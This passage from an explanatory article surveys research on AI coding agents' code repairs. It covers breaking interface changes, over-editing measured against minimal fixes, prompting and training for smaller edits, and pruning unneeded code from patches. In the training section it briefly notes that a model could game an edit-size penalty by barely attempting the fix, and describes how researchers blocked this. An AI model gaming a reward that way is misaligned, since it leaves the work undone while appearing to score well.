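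MiniMax-M3 had a similar problem with an online shop, though in this case no compiler reported the mismatch. The model had to add missing parts of the backend, the server code that supplies data to the web pages. Its new components for products, carts, orders and group purchases returned sensible data when the researchers called them directly. However, the web pages sent their requests to different addresses from the ones these components used. The first page loaded, but navigation and data retrieval failed, and the execution score stayed at 1 out of 2.

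Both projects were incomplete from the start, so these are unfinished repairs, not regressions. They still suggest why the same mistake is easier to fix in some programs than in others. The Scala compiler checked each function against its callers and listed the files that needed attention. The shop's web pages and server communicated through text addresses, which an ordinary compiler does not compare, so only someone who opened the shop and clicked through it would find the fault.

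The same work is needed when the interface belongs to someone else. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 203 tasks in which a new version of a library breaks a project that uses it. One project listed files with the JavaScript library glob. Its code called `glob.sync`, but the new version names this function `globSync`, so both the import and the call had to change. The project's test file also used the old name.

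To confirm that the library caused each failure, Luo and colleagues required the developers' repair to pass the updated tests with the new library version and fail them with the old one. They asked the agents to upgrade the library without showing them the developers' repair or the updated tests.

The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, completed 100 of the 203 tasks. In many failures, the agents updated some of the affected files but missed others. Luo and colleagues then instructed agents to read the library's migration guide, update the affected code throughout the project, and test the result. With these instructions, the number of completed tasks rose by 15.0% for Copilot and 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, both running GPT-5.5. Because the three instructions were tested together, the results don't show how much of the gain came from updating code throughout the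 project.

### How often agents and people change interfaces

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared the breaking changes in pull requests by agents and by people, using public Python projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. The agents were Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Codex, in versions from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers selected pull requests that added features, fixed bugs, improved performance, refactored code or did routine maintenance. They split each one into file patches, the changes one commit makes to one file, and excluded tests, examples and other supporting files. This left 23,333 patches by agents and 36,991 by people.

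For every patch, their tool rebuilt the changed fragments of code from before and after the edit. It parsed both versions into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, and compared them. It looked for 17 patterns from earlier research on Python interfaces, such as a removed function, a renamed class or a changed parameter. The researchers group these patterns into removals, modifications and additions. The table gives the share of patches with at least one match.

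| Type of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All patches | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents changed interfaces about half as often as people did when fixing bugs, the work closest to a repair loop, but more often than people did in performance work, refactoring and chores. Ferdous and colleagues therefore recommend stricter review of agents' maintenance work. That seems sensible, although they did not measure whether the agents were attempting larger or harder refactorings than the people.

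The rates for each type of work are more informative than the overall rates. The human average of 7.40% is so close to the rate for new features that features must make up at least about 86% of the human patches. The overall comparison therefore depends heavily on how people write features, which has little to do with repair.

The tool also flagged a smaller share of the agents' pull requests, finding a potential breaking change in 11.3% of them and 21.2% of the human ones. But the human pull requests contained about 36 file patches each, compared with about five for the agents, so the tool had many more places to find a match.

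A match is not necessarily a regression. Developers often remove or rename a function on purpose and update every caller in the same pull request, and the tool still counts this as a potential breaking change. It also counts changes to functions that nothing else uses. Two of the researchers checked 94 matches by hand, and one confirmed 90 as instances of the patterns while the other confirmed 88. The tool therefore seldom reports a pattern that isn't there, but this check doesn't measure how many breaking changes the tool misses or whether any program stopped working.

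Project maintainers' decisions are weak evidence on that last question. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025, of which maintainers rejected 92. It attributed only one rejection to new bugs or a broken interface. But maintainers gave no reason for 59 of the rejections, and they can also merge a change without noticing that it breaks something.

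The largest gap in the comparison is that it leaves out most changes in behaviour. The tool checks only syntax, so it cannot detect most changes to return values, exceptions or state, and agents might compare better or worse with people on those. It would miss the bad repair of the price module, because `parse_price(text)` and `cart_total(rows)` keep their names and parameters.

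## Rewriting more than the bug requires: measurements on single functions

A repair can keep a function's name and parameters but replace most of its body. Each replaced line might change behaviour that the tests don't check, and is another line a reviewer has to read. To measure this over-editing, researchers need to know how small the repair could have been. That is hard to establish for a real bug, so they usually inject a small bug into a correct function and treat undoing it as the minimal fix.

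### Comparing a repair with the minimal fix

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, injected bugs into the reference solutions of 400 BigCodeBench problems. They changed one or two places in each solution, for example by turning `<` into `<=` or shifting a list index by one, and kept the result only if it failed the problem's tests. The functions average about ten lines of code. Half of the minimal fixes change a single token (a name, number, operator or other unit of code), and none changes more than two lines.

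To measure the size of an edit, they count the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version of the function into the other. Dividing this count by the number of tokens in the longer version gives a distance *d* between 0 and 1. If *C* is the function with the injected bug, *G* the minimal fix and *M* the model's repair, the excess edit distance is

*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

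Suppose the injected bug makes `average_price` in the price module multiply where it should divide:

```python
return cart_total(rows) * len(rows)
```

This line has ten tokens and the fix replaces one of them, so *d*(*G*, *C*) is 0.1. A model might write this instead:

```python
if not rows:
    return 0.0
return cart_total(rows) / len(rows)
```

The repair has 16 tokens, of which six are new and one is a replacement. That makes *d*(*M*, *C*) 7/16, or about 0.44, and the excess about 0.34.

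The extra check also changes the interface. A caller that relied on the division-by-zero error to detect an empty list now receives an average of zero.

Zhu and colleagues also compare the cognitive complexity of the repair with that of the minimal fix. This score rises with each branch and with nesting, so the extra check adds one point. They calculate both measures only for repairs that pass the tests.

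To validate the measures, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where the developers reached a majority, they found the repair with the lower excess distance easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. The second figure is unsurprising, since faithfulness to the original is nearly what the distance measures. Added complexity matched their choices less often, at 72.7% for ease of review and 69.2% for faithfulness.

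In a separate audit of 100 passing repairs with high excess, one reviewer found unnecessary edits in 79 and valid alternative fixes in 17, and could not decide on 4. High excess therefore usually indicates over-editing, but a reasonable fix can also score high because it differs from the reference.

### What models add to a repair

In one task, the injected bug was an off-by-one boundary that a one-line change could fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and wrote 60 new ones, which checked inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Its version and the one-line fix both passed all five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, and newer models did not consistently write less.

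Repairs that large are unusual. Five leading models produced 8,195 passing repairs on a larger set of variants of the same problems. About half had an excess of 0.1 or less, and 530 (6.5%) had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 sorted these 530 into categories, placing some in more than one.

| Kind of over-edit | Share of the 530 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 had to correct one check on the input data, and also added JSON parsing and new error handling |
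| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 wrote processor measurements as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Extra features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 added a legend, a grid and extra lines to a plot |

GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs itself. Without them, the share with defensive checks falls to 53.0% and the share with rewritten data flow rises to 69.7%, so the order of the two most common categories depends on which models are in the sample.

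Changed outputs and side effects matter most for regressions. For instance, a program that reads the processor log line by line would fail on the new array. Smaller repairs made such changes too. GPT-5.5 also labelled the other passing repairs, and its figures imply that about 1,600 of the 8,195, roughly one in five, changed an output or side effect. Around 1,400 of those had an excess below 0.5. The share was only 1.6% among repairs no larger than the minimal fix, so edit size seems to be a useful warning sign. However, GPT-5.5 labelled the patches by reading them, without running them to confirm a difference, and five models that labelled a sample agreed only moderately on this category.

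Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce over-editing. With an ordinary request, it slightly reduced excess edits for most of the models Zhu and colleagues compared, but slightly increased them for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also added more complexity when it reasoned. Larger models did not always edit less either. In the 2024 Qwen2.5-Coder family, success generally improved with size, but the excess distance rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

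### Scoring each edited line and each bug

The excess distance gives one number for the whole function, so it cannot show which of several bugs a model fixed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) scores them separately. Its main set has 5,751 Python programs with one to four single-line bugs, which language models wrote and unit tests confirmed. To check whether a model fixed a particular bug, the benchmark combines the model's edits for that bug with the known fixes for all the others and runs the tests. It then calculates

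precision = lines needed for the bugs the model fixed / lines the model edited

recall = bugs the model fixed / bugs injected

A valid fix may need slightly more code than the reference, so the benchmark credits up to two extra lines per bug if the fix fails without them.

Suppose the price module has two injected bugs. `parse_price` returns every price with a minus sign, and `average_price` multiplies where it should divide. Each bug can be fixed by changing one line. The table shows scores for four possible patches.

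| Patch | Lines edited | Precision | Recall | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes both bugs and changes nothing else | 2 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | Pass |
| Fixes only `parse_price` | 1 | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% | Fail |
| Fixes both and harmlessly rewrites six other lines | 8 | 2/8 = 25% | 2/2 = 100% | Pass |
| Fixes both, but also replaces `continue` in `load_rows` with `price = None` | 3 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/2 = 100% | Fail |

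The last patch causes a regression because malformed lines now put `None` into the total. Its recall is still 100%, since recall covers only the injected bugs.

Although every model had instructions to fix only the bugs and make minimal edits, models with similar pass rates differed widely in precision.

| Model | Passed all tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
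| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

GPT-5.1-Codex passed about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a much smaller share of the lines it edited were necessary. Its true precision is probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because the benchmark missed some correct fixes. A program that passes every test should have no injected bugs left, so average recall should be at least as high as the pass rate, but for GPT-5.1-Codex it was lower. The researchers inspected passing patches with imperfect recall and found that 70% were correct but had moved or restructured the code too much for the benchmark to match them to the bugs. Those patches do contain large rewrites, but the benchmark counts even the lines that fix the bugs as unnecessary.

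The difference between models also appeared in newer releases. On a second set with multi-line bugs, including some in files from real repositories, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% with a precision of 60.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85.1% with a precision of 77.8%.

On 500 of the programs, models could make up to three further attempts. They saw their failed versions, and in one of the two setups they also received the tests and error messages. Pass rates rose in both setups, but precision usually stayed the same or fell. One likely reason is that nothing in a failure report prompts a model to undo an unnecessary change. Claude Code had the highest precision of the systems that received test feedback, at only about 50%.

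### Whether large repairs break more code

Over-editing caused some of the test failures in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. The researchers inspected patches that contained correct edits but failed the tests. In 39.2% of them, the model had fixed every injected bug but broken something else, as in the last row of the price example. In another 31.4%, it had made no unnecessary edits but missed a bug. In the remaining 29.4%, it had both missed a bug and made unnecessary or harmful edits.

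The evidence is weaker for large repairs that pass. The researchers took 216 passing patches from the competitive programming part of the benchmark, all different from the reference solution, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with larger hidden test suites. LeetCode accepted 212. The four rejected patches had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted ones. This is consistent with rewriting causing hidden failures, but four patches are too few to establish it.

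Competitive programming also favours rewrites, because the problem statement specifies what the program must do and no other code depends on how the program does it. The tests therefore cannot detect damage to callers, so the LeetCode result doesn't show that large repairs are safe in general. Nor do the high excess distances that Zhu and colleagues report show that the repairs are wrong.

Injected bugs may also make over-editing look worse than it is in practice. The code around an injected bug is correct by construction, whereas a developer's faulty function may have several problems and need a broader repair. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* argues that its bugs are realistic because experts asked to tell them apart from bugs in an older benchmark, DebugBench, were right 55% of the time, close to chance. But the paper describes DebugBench as synthetic, so the result is little evidence that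 the bugs resemble those developers make.

### Asking for smaller edits

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to preserve the original code. Zhu and colleagues compared the prompt "Fix and complete my function" with the same prompt plus the clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Both versions also told the model not to change the function's parameters, default values or description.

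On average across 50 model settings, the clause reduced the excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and the added complexity by 26.6%. It also raised first-attempt success by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings. The table gives results for five of the models with reasoning turned on.

| Model | Success: plain request | Success: with the clause | Excess: plain request | Excess: with the clause |
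|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 93.0% | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 87.7% | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 83.3% | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 77.0% | 0.265 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 81.0% | 0.395 | 0.226 |

GPT-5.4 made the largest edits of the five and gained the most from the clause. If models sometimes break a function by rewriting it, asking them to preserve it should prevent some failures, and the rise in success is consistent with that. But the clause also gives models a hint that most of the code is right, which was true of every task here but would not be true of every function in a real project. The plain request may also have exaggerated the problem, because "complete" can be read as an invitation to add code.

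More specific instructions reduced edits further. Zhu and colleagues tried several on Qwen3-14B, which had an excess of 0.123 with the plain request and 0.074 with the clause. Limiting the model to three changed lines cut the excess to 0.024, with almost no change in success. Telling it to locate the bug before fixing it gave an excess of 0.050 and the highest success rate, 81.3% compared with 79.0% for the plain request. The difference is about nine tasks, which is only weak evidence that locating the bug first improves success.

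When *Precise Debugging Benchmark* removed such instructions and let models debug freely, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's stayed below 20%. Some models' high precision in the main results therefore depends partly on how well they follow these instructions.

Older models responded less predictably. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two of them for minimal changes to faulty code in Verilog, a circuit-description language. First-attempt success rose from 57% to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash but fell from 70% to 56% for GPT-4. In *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a similar request raised the success of the small model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on real Java bugs from 5.8% to 8.3%, but its average edit grew slightly.

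### Training models to edit less

Over-editing may come partly from training that rewards only correctness. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 2024 model, with two scores. One gave credit for any repair that passed the tests, and the other also considered the size of the edit. They then measured how often a first attempt was correct, and how often it was correct and changed no more lines than the reference fix.

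| Training | Python: correct | Python: correct and minimal | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Rewarding correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Rewarding correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training for correctness alone made the model better at passing tests but much worse at making small repairs. Including edit size in the training reversed the decline in small repairs without reducing correctness. But with a smaller model, the same method lowered Python success by 1.5 points compared with training for correctness alone.

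One of their examples is a function that should round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The faulty version rounded them toward zero. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the whole function, which fixed 14.5 but still turned −14.5 into −14. The model also trained to keep edits small swapped the two rounding functions and changed nothing else.

The penalty needs some care, because a model could earn a small edit cost by barely trying to fix the bug. Ke and colleagues gave incorrect repairs a score of 0. For each faulty program the model generated a group of repairs, and they penalised large edits only if enough of the group were correct. A correct repair then scored

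*R* = 1 − *βP*

where *P* is between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the edit was compared with the other correct repairs in the group, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. A correct repair therefore always beat an incorrect one at the settings they used. With the same threshold for the group, raising *β* from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered Python success from 91.2% to 88.8%.

Zhu and colleagues used a harsher score for Qwen3-4B. A passing repair scored 0.1 minus its excess distance and a failed one scored −0.2, so any passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scored below a failure. The version of `average_price` with the extra check would score −0.24, worse than leaving the bug in place. This ranking is strange for such a short function, where a few tokens make up a large share of the code.

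The method still generalised well. Zhu and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. Two used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. One version used the minimal fixes as answers, and the other used the smallest of the model's own passing repairs. The third alternative was preference training, which uses pairs of passing repairs to train the model to prefer the smaller one. They tested each model on the kinds of bug it was trained on and on 20 new kinds, such as swapped `break` and `continue` statements. The last column shows the change in each model's score on LiveCodeBench, which they used to check general coding ability.

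| Training | Success: seen kinds | Success: new kinds | Excess: new kinds | LiveCodeBench change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on minimal fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Fine-tuning on its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

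Fine-tuning on minimal fixes seems to have taught the model to reverse particular kinds of injected bugs. It did very little unnecessary editing on new kinds of bugs, but that measurement covers only the minority of its repairs that passed. Reinforcement learning kept success high and also reduced edits on real Java bugs, although the trained models fixed only 7.0% and 14.5% of those bugs, slightly fewer than before training.

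Supervised training does not always fail in this way. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs, and gave extra weight to the parts of each corrected program that matched the faulty one, so the model learned to copy working code as well as to change the fault. After this training, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fixed 10.1% of Defects4J bugs on the first attempt, compared with 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs. The average edit in successful repairs fell from 93.5 to 80.7 characters. The method also changed the order of the examples and which parts of the text the model learned from. With those changes already in place, adding the extra weight raised success from 8.3% to 10.1%.

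In one Java bug, a loop stopped at the first option it should have skipped, and the fix was to replace `break` with `continue`. The untrained model rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. The model with ordinary fine-tuning passed them but added an unnecessary check for empty values. The model trained to preserve code made only the required replacement.

All of these methods use edit size as a stand-in for the risk of breaking something. *BoostAPR* (2026) likewise subtracts a capped penalty for large edits from its training score. Rerunning the tests that passed before the repair is a more direct approach. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), a repair earns 1 if it fixes the failing test and breaks none of the tests that passed before, and 0 otherwise. Edit size doesn't affect this score, so a large repair can earn 1, and even a one-word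 edit earns 0 if it breaks a passing test. The score doesn't protect behaviour that the tests don't cover, so a penalty on edit size may still help there.

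## Targeted edits and large patches in whole repositories

Real bugs in whole repositories have no known smallest fix, so researchers usually compare an agent's patch with the one the project's developers wrote.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared the successful patches of 28 repair systems with the developers' patches for the same SWE-bench Verified tasks. The systems came from the benchmark's public rankings in November 2025. Each system changed more lines on average than the developers did, and the median system changed about 2.2 times as many.

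That ratio doesn't show whether the extra lines were necessary. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* by splitting patches into pieces and removing one piece at a time.

### Reverting one block at a time

They used 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of these, 6,728 runs were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks that mostly add features. They processed each run in four steps:

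1. Replay the agent's edits and record which step last changed each line.
2. Split the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, with a new file counting as one block.
3. Revert one block, keep the rest of the patch, and rerun the task's tests. If a test fails, the block is needed.
4. Label the step that wrote the block, for example as debugging, writing the fix or revising it. GPT-6.1 Sol assigned most of these labels.

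Suppose an agent's patch to the price module makes `parse_price` remove the comma from its input, makes `average_price` return zero for an empty list, and adds a test. Reverting the first change makes the comma test fail, so that change is needed. Reverting the second leaves all ten original tests passing, so it is unneeded, and half of the code change is needed overall. The new test is counted separately because the benchmark discards agents' changes to its test files before grading.

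Goel and colleagues graded the developers' patches in the same way. Every patch in the study had already passed its tests, so the results cover only changes that the tests did not catch and don't measure how often agents break tested behaviour.

### Why agents' patches are longer

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. Much of that difference arises because the comparison counts the agents' tests but not the developers', which the benchmark stores separately from their fixes. Outside test files, the median ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86.

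The extra edits consist of all test edits and every other block that the task's tests did not need. On SWE-bench, 61% of them were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and 5% comments and formatting. On DeepSWE, 58% were code and 26% tests, so the SWE-bench result does not hold for larger features.

Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 small bugs into patched code from 271 tasks. The tests that the agents added caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's tests. A reviewer who rejected these patches for their length would lose some protection against later regressions.

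Test edits and reproduction scripts are a weaker explanation for the older systems' large patches. For the median system that Luo and colleagues studied, only seven successful patches included edited tests or reproduction scripts. One system, Trae, had no such patches but still changed about twice as many lines as the developers did.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies calculated their ratios. Luo and colleagues calculated a ratio for each task and averaged the ratios, which gives tiny fixes a lot of weight. If developers change 2 lines in one task and 40 in another, and an agent changes 8 and 40, the average ratio is 2.5, but the agent changed only 14% more lines in total. Goel and colleagues calculated their code ratio from totals. The newer models may also write more compact code, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate that effect.

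Luo and colleagues also found little sign that asking for small patches works. Systems explicitly told to keep patches minimal changed 3.1 times as many lines as the developers, and systems not told to do so changed 2.9 times as many. This comparison is weak evidence about the instruction itself, because the 28 systems also differed in their models, tools and search methods. In the single-function experiments, which changed only the prompt, a request to preserve the original code did shrink edits.

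The same caution applies to their finding that systems which repeatedly revised their patches changed 5.1 times as many lines as the developers, compared with 2.0 times for systems that did not. In Goel and colleagues' runs, code written while revising a fix was unneeded only slightly more often than code from the first fix (29% against 25%).

In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found that in everyday work, agents' merged pull requests were smaller and touched fewer files than people's. But the agents and people were doing different tasks, so the difference may only reflect the kind of work developers give agents.

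### How much of the code is needed

On SWE-bench Verified, the share of code blocks that were needed averaged 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and only three, all Gemini Flash models, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, the averages were 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. This average understates the problem because a successful patch with only one block always counts as having no unneeded blocks, and half of the developers' patches had only one. If every block counts equally across all patches, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' were unneeded.

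Developers presumably had a reason for most of that 33%, which suggests the tests miss a lot of intended behaviour. To check, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the code in each unneeded block, then ran them on the full patch, the patch without the block, and the developer's version. Under this stricter check, a block also counts as needed if the developer's version behaves like the full patch and unlike the patch without the block.

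| A code block counts as needed if reverting it ... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| makes a test fail or removes behaviour that the developer's version has | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| makes a test fail or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The stricter check reverses the gap and puts developers 4.5 points ahead, mainly because it uses the developer's version as the standard. The developer's full patch is itself that standard, so any block in it that affects behaviour counts as needed. An agent's block counts as needed only if the developer happened to make the same change, so the check reclassified 84% of the developers' unneeded blocks but only 35% of the agents'. When any block that changes behaviour counts as needed for both groups, agents are again slightly ahead.

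Neither rule shows who over-edits more, because the stricter check penalises an agent for sensible improvements that the developer didn't make, and the looser one rewards it for any side effect, even a harmful one.

For regressions, the effects of the unneeded blocks matter more than the ranking. Of the 3,559 agent blocks tested with scripts, 89% changed behaviour, often by raising or suppressing an exception on inputs close to those in the bug report. This includes 35% where the developer made the same change, so those blocks were probably part of a proper fix. In another 45%, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block, so the agent had changed something that the developer had not. These 1,586 blocks amount to roughly one for every four successful patches. Some may be improvements, but nobody asked for them and the benchmark's tests did not check them.

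Mistakes in unneeded code are also harder to catch. The benchmark's tests detected 83% of the bugs inserted into needed code and 31% of those inserted into unneeded code. This gap is partly true by definition, because a block counts as unneeded only if the tests pass without it. Even so, a patch with more unneeded code has more places where a regression can go undetected.

Models that solve more tasks don't necessarily write less unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. Across all 18 models, the share of code that was needed was unrelated to the success rate on SWE-bench Verified. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

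### Removing unneeded code afterwards

Goel and colleagues found that steps that wrote the fix produced 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks, and steps that revised it produced 11%. Debugging steps produced only 154 blocks (4%), although the researchers had predicted before the study that debugging would account for much of the unneeded code. Cleaning up leftover debugging code before submitting would therefore remove little of it.

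Stopping earlier did not help either. In runs where the agent kept editing after its own tests first passed, most of the unneeded code was already there at that point. The needed share of the patch was 0.710 then and 0.700 in the final version.

The researchers then tried two ways of removing it from finished patches. In a self-audit, the model reviews its complete patch and drops each block it cannot justify. In pruning, a program reverts one code block at a time and leaves it out if the available tests still pass, but always keeps at least one block in the patch. Neither method uses the benchmark's fail-to-pass tests. The table shows how both score on the stricter check.

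| Method | Patches | Unneeded blocks found | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 36% | 66% | 98% |
| Pruning with the repository's existing tests | 2,495 | 45% | 22% | 80% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 2,495 | 67% | 40% | 87% |
| Pruning with both sets of tests | 2,495 | 67% | 46% | 89% |
| Removing only blocks that both the audit and pruning with both sets would remove | 2,344 | 27% | 68% | 98% |

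The existing tests work poorly on their own because most of them passed before the repair, so they can't show that the fix is needed. Adding the agent's tests protects the behaviour the agent thought to check, but even then, more than half of the blocks that pruning removed were needed.

The 89% also overstates how safe pruning was. Of the 2,495 patches, 1,468 had a single code block, so pruning could not change them. The roughly 270 failures must therefore have come from the other 1,027, so pruning broke about 26% of the patches it could have changed. To reduce risk, an agent would do better to start with the self-audit, which misses most of the unneeded code but seldom removes the fix.

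Luo and colleagues instead trained a small model, RECAP, to rewrite finished patches more briefly. On patches from four repair systems, it reduced the average number of changed lines from 3.4 times that of the developers' patches to about the same number.

RECAP broke 93 of 1,300 correct patches (7%) and turned 121 of 689 incorrect ones correct (18%). At these rates, gains and losses cancel out when about 71% of the patches are correct beforehand, so shortening patches, like any other round of repair, has less to gain from systems that already solve most tasks. Luo and colleagues take the 121 recoveries as evidence that excess code had been preventing the patches from working. That may be true of some, but RECAP also had the bug report and could rewrite the fix itself, so others may be successful second attempts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the same material with only a prompt, each system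 lost between 29 and 44 solved tasks.

### Edit format, patch size and changed behaviour

These four edits to the price module show that three things can vary separately: how the model writes an edit, how many lines change, and how the program's behaviour changes. Discussions of "small edits" often confuse them.

| Edit | Format | Lines changed | Unintended change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
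| Remove the comma in `parse_price` | Search/replace | 1 | None |
| Remove the comma in `parse_price` | Whole-file | 1 | None |
| Rename the local variables in `load_rows` | Whole-file | 6 | None |
| Replace `continue` with `price = 0.0` in `load_rows` | Search/replace | 1 | Malformed lines lower the average |

The edit format mainly affects cost and whether the edit can be applied. A search/replace edit fails if its search text doesn't match the file exactly. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found that most edit by replacing exact passages. Aider has 13 formats and chooses one to suit the model. In tests for *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), search/replace edits were about as accurate as rewriting whole blocks, while a format that mixed changed lines with unchanged ones was less accurate.

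*SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose the format for each edit. Qwen3-8B made the edits, while GPT-5 decided what to change. The pair solved 69.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.4% when Qwen3-8B could use only search/replace edits. The difference is two or three tasks, but the cost fell by 12%.

Luo and colleagues found a negligible difference in patch size between systems that wrote structured edits and systems that wrote ordinary diffs. Search/replace edits caused more damage per round in Wang-Lin and colleagues' loops without tests, but neither that study nor *SWE-Edit* measured regressions by edit format in a repository with tests.

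Size is a better warning sign than format, but still a crude one. Goel and colleagues checked whether a block's size could predict if it lay outside every function the developer had changed. Size did no better than chance, while their test of whether the block was needed did noticeably better. Patch reviewers will find it more useful to ask what each block changes than how long it is.

### When several places have to change

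A targeted edit is safer when the fault is local and many callers depend on the surrounding code. In the comma bug, for example, `parse_price` alone decides which characters a price may contain, and a one-line change there preserves the `ValueError` that other code relies on. The more callers a function has, the more likely it is that one of them depends on something no test covers. None of these studies grouped bugs by number of callers, so this advice is based on how interfaces work rather than on a measured effect.

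Even a one-line edit is safe only if it leaves the interface unchanged. When the interface has to change, a small patch can be more dangerous than a large one. *MultiFixer* (2026), which presents a system for bugs that need edits in several places, describes a Java method whose parameter list had to change, along with every call to it. In another of its bugs, a function had to be written before the faulty call could be corrected. In either case, a patch that stops after the first edit leaves the program inconsistent.

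Bug fixes often change more than one place in the code. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) report that the developers' fixes did so for 220 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They gave four agents 404 bugs with such fixes, mostly in Java projects, and told them to run the tests and avoid regressions.

| Agent and model | All tests passed | Patches that left more tests failing than before |
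|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | 1.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 87.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 27.0% | 10.4% |

The last column understates regressions, because a patch that fixes two tests and breaks one counts as an improvement. One Qwen patch still left 543 more tests failing than before. The two stronger agents seldom made things worse overall, so needing several edits is not in itself a reason to avoid a repair. Claude Code fixed all 65 bugs with edits in a single method and 13 of the 15 with edits scattered most widely across the project.

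The number of places developers changed is only a rough guide to how many had to change. Claude Code fixed 375 of the bugs, but it edited every file the developers had edited for only 267 bugs, so at least 108 of its repairs left out one or more of those files. One of these repairs was for a class that crashed when it compared a missing value. The developers added a safe comparison to a shared utility class, used it in the faulty class, and deleted another class. Claude Code only added checks for missing values to the faulty class.

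Both versions pass all the tests. Claude Code's is less likely to break other code, because the developers' version deletes a class that other code may still use. But the developers' version gives other classes a safe comparison to use, which may prevent the same bug elsewhere. Which is better depends on whether the fault was one careless comparison or the lack of a safe way to compare, and the failing test doesn't show which it was.

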